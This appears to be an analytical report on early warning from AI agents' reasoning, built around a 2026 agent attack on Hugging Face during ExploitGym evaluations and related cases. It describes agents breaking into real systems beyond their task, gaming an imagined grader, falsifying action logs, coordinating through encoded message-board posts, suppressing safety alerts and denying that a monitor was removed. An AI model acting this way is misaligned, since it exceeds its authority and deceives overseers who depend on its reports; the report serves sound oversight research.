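### A warning to the wrong person

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers try to break a group of personal agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, a chat server and long-term memory. They could edit their own daily logs and identity files. In several of the eleven cases the study describes, an agent reported finishing a task, but the state of the computer contradicted the report.

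One agent, Ash, promised to keep a secret for a woman who was not its owner, and she later asked it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then confirmed when Ash checked with her again. Ash then announced that the reset was complete, but it had lost access to its mail without properly checking whether the secret was gone.

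Ash described the drastic step clearly before taking it, as an early warning should. But it sought approval from the person who wanted the email deleted rather than from its owner, who had the authority to refuse.

Shapira and colleagues invited attacks on the agents and looked for vulnerabilities, so their cases show that such failures happen but not how often.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a longer period.

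The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified security flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them found they could leave messages for each other on a shared server. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

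Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

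The table gives the time between each event and the first breach, in which an agent got a Hugging Face server to release data it should not have.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Time before the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | 60 days |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared server | 15 days |
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board | 54 hours |
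| 9 July, 08:00 | The same agent considers asking the others for Hugging Face credentials | 45 hours |
| 10 July, 09:40 | Another agent finds working credentials and posts them | 19 hours |
| 11 July, 04:40 | First breach | 0 |
| 11 July, 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 hours after |

METR reconstructed most of the times within transcripts. They were usually accurate to within minutes, but some could be hours out.

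### How much warning the text gave

The lead time depends on what a monitor would have flagged. The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task. A monitor could have flagged it as unauthorised communication 54 hours before the breach, but nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. The first text in METR's account that pointed to Hugging Face came about 45 hours before the breach, when the agent wondered in its reasoning whether anyone on the board had credentials for the site.

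A monitor could have missed the first message and still given early warning. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and agents often expressed great excitement about the board in their reasoning. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of the 53 agents, and those chances were independent, the chance of it flagging at least one would have been 1 − 0.95⁵³, or about 93%. About 51 hours would still have remained.

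Individual agents gave far less warning. Once the attack was under way, agents that discovered the board joined in very quickly, so a monitor that judged each session separately might have had only minutes of warning from these late arrivals. Only someone who treated an alarm in one session as a reason to check all the others would have had two days of warning.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach means the first access on 11 July, the alarm would have come before any agent posted the credentials, so the earlier cheating or the message board would have triggered it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a day's notice would have given them ample time to act.

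This estimate benefits from hindsight, however, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The estimate also comes without a false-alarm rate, so it does not show how many harmless evaluations would have set off the same alarm.

### Drift during training

OpenAI also found signs of drift when it went back and used monitors to read the reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more common as training went on. Some had earned rewards, which reinforced the behaviour.

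OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A supervisor who counted every instance equally would therefore have seen no trend.

A smaller version of the misconduct also appeared during training. On 13 May, 59 days before the breach, an agent looked for a missing file using a Hugging Face credential that someone had exposed on the internet. OpenAI found these signs only after the incident, but they suggest that text from training can reveal drift weeks ahead, provided someone sorts the cases by seriousness.

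### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI monitored the reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations, so nobody was reading the text that would have given two days' warning.

Some people at OpenAI had nevertheless seen signs of the problem. In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, 14 days before the breach, security software detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

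The server failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. An alert about unusual account activity came on 19 July, eight days after the breach, and finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluations.

The June alert was triggered by the agents' actions rather than by anything they wrote, and it came earlier than any warning on the main message board could have. The incident is therefore a weaker argument for reading agents' reasoning. OpenAI also tested a tool that reviews certain actions before an agent carries them out, and found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Running a monitor over the same transcripts with and without the reasoning would show whether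 including it makes the first alarm come earlier.

Even the list of tasks contained a strong signal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI could have watched the agents on those tasks more closely, or not set the tasks, before any agent had written anything.

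### What agents wrote before joining the attack

METR had AI models analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models classified 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

Agents often recognised in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

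OpenAI quotes agents that made the same judgement and stayed out, including one that wrote, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Recognising the attack as wrong therefore did not reliably distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused. This is a serious weakness when predicting what one agent will do next, but it matters less for discovering the attack, because an agent that refuses to take part still describes what the others are doing.

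A refusal could also be short-lived. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A supervisor who read only the refusal would have missed the agent's reversal within minutes.

No agent is known to have tried to alert a person. When METR searched all its transcripts, it found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some decided it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote. These agents had not looked for a way to report the problem. A reporting tool like the one in the training experiments would have given them a way, but agents that were already attacking might not have used it.

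### Notes for a successor

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent joined the message board with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. It asked for the older agent's notes. The older agent reasoned, "We should share full notes compressed," and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. It also told the new agent that the agents had worked out the hidden code but needed more research because the grader was strict.

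The newcomer relied on these notes and skipped checks that the older agent had already made. It then became one of the main coordinators on the board and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

One agent's notes helped spread a false belief and a plan for cheating to many other agents. In earlier experiments, agents picked up drift from a predecessor's transcript. In this case, the agents passed on their work voluntarily, and the receiving agent had asked for it.

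The notes existed almost two days before the breach, but they would have been a poor source of warning. The agent had compressed the file and posted it in encoded pieces, so a search for suspicious words would have found none. Such pieces made up most of the 1.2 million entries on the board, and METR decoded only 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. The messages themselves were dense strings of abbreviations. By contrast, the older agent had announced the handover in plain English in its reasoning.

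### When the action log is wrong

Checking an agent's statements against a log of its actions works only if the log is accurate. Some of these agents set out to falsify their logs so that the imagined grader would believe they had obtained the hidden codes honestly. METR found false entries for some actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of them appeared to be small tests.

The agents wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning. METR looked for evidence that agents planned to disguise their reasoning from the grader and found none. In these cases, the reasoning revealed that the log was unreliable.

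OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about how far the tampering went. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, while METR reports false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. METR also warns that its search could have missed more skilful tampering.

### AI readers that take the agent's side

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, often many millions of tokens. METR therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

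In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and described the change as a temporary network diagnostic. The AI reader that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader, which METR used to review the write-up, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

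The reviewer had accepted the attackers' approval of one another as a reason for leniency. The same bias would be dangerous in a live monitor, as suggested by the controlled tests in which monitors explained away suspicious actions. Agents in this incident cited their peers' conduct as a reason to carry on, so a monitor persuaded by this reasoning would have become less suspicious as the attack spread.

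The bias also affects METR's own conclusions. METR reports that agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, but this finding depends on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warns that the summaries may be too charitable to the agents and may make their cooperation look more impressive than it was. Some of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR could not rule out deliberate distortion, although it noticed no specific case of lying.

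Changing the prompts helped somewhat. Another partial remedy is to use several models as readers. OpenAI does this for its internal coding sessions, according to a staff member. A supervisor could also have people read a random sample of the sessions the AI readers cleared.

### A denial and four candid break-ins

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents weakened the monitoring of other AI systems during ordinary work. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes both.

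In one case, a researcher told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack. The agent first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, and its subagent, a second agent working under it, warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor continued to record problems, but no person received an alert. The agent truthfully told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but it did not mention the suppressed alerts.

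In the other case, one agent instructed another, running on GPT-6 Astra, never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it changed the requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" for the code they were copying. Astra and the subagent then took this as permission to remove the monitor. Astra reported that the work was done but did not mention the change. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

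The Astra case shows how a rule can weaken as agents rewrite it. A strict prohibition became a matter of judgement in a single handover. A monitor that compared the instructions an agent received with those it passed on could have raised an alarm before the subagent acted.

It also shows the danger of relying on direct questions, because the user asked exactly the right one and got a false answer. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour, so it is unclear whether Astra knew its answer was false. In both cases, the agent had considered in its reasoning whether the monitor should stay on, so the reasoning was a better source than the final report. But OpenAI's systems did not stop either run automatically, and neither case received the severity rating that alerts the security team immediately.

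Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic found that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but had not tried to conceal anything.

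An agent that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide a break-in, so a monitor looking for deceit could have missed all four. It would have been better to look for signs that an agent was dismissing evidence about where it was. The two companies' findings can't be used to compare their models fairly, because the tasks were so different and each company assessed its own agents.

### Sessions that nobody examined

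Investigators usually start with known misconduct and read back through the agent's earlier records. They can establish that a warning existed, and sometimes how early it came, but not how often similar text appears without misconduct following.

METR's transcripts illustrate the problem, because most of them came from a search for agents that had used the message board, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 30,000 others, and 5% of them considered going outside their task but did not, 1,500 harmless transcripts would contain the same kind of alarming text as the transcripts of the 700 attackers. The true number could be far higher or lower.

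The 700 attackers are also closer to a single case than to 700 independent ones for estimating how reliably reasoning gives early warning. Nearly all ran on the same model, and they read the same messages and copied one another.

Known cases may also over-represent candid agents. The newsletter thezvi points out that the models known to have escaped their test environments mostly did so to report that they had finished a task. If a model escaped for another reason and didn't disclose it, people might never find out. Investigators who study only known escapes would then overestimate how openly agents write about escaping.

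Zhang's approach avoids part of this problem by starting with all the sessions in a collection, including uneventful ones. But Zhang measured how often misconduct occurred, and a test of early warning would also have to count suspicious text that was not followed by misconduct. A company could do this by recording each alarm and its time as it is raised, before anyone knows how the session will end. Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of the reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If OpenAI kept the uneventful sessions and published the number of false alarms, outsiders could calculate the lead time and the false-alarm rate from real use.
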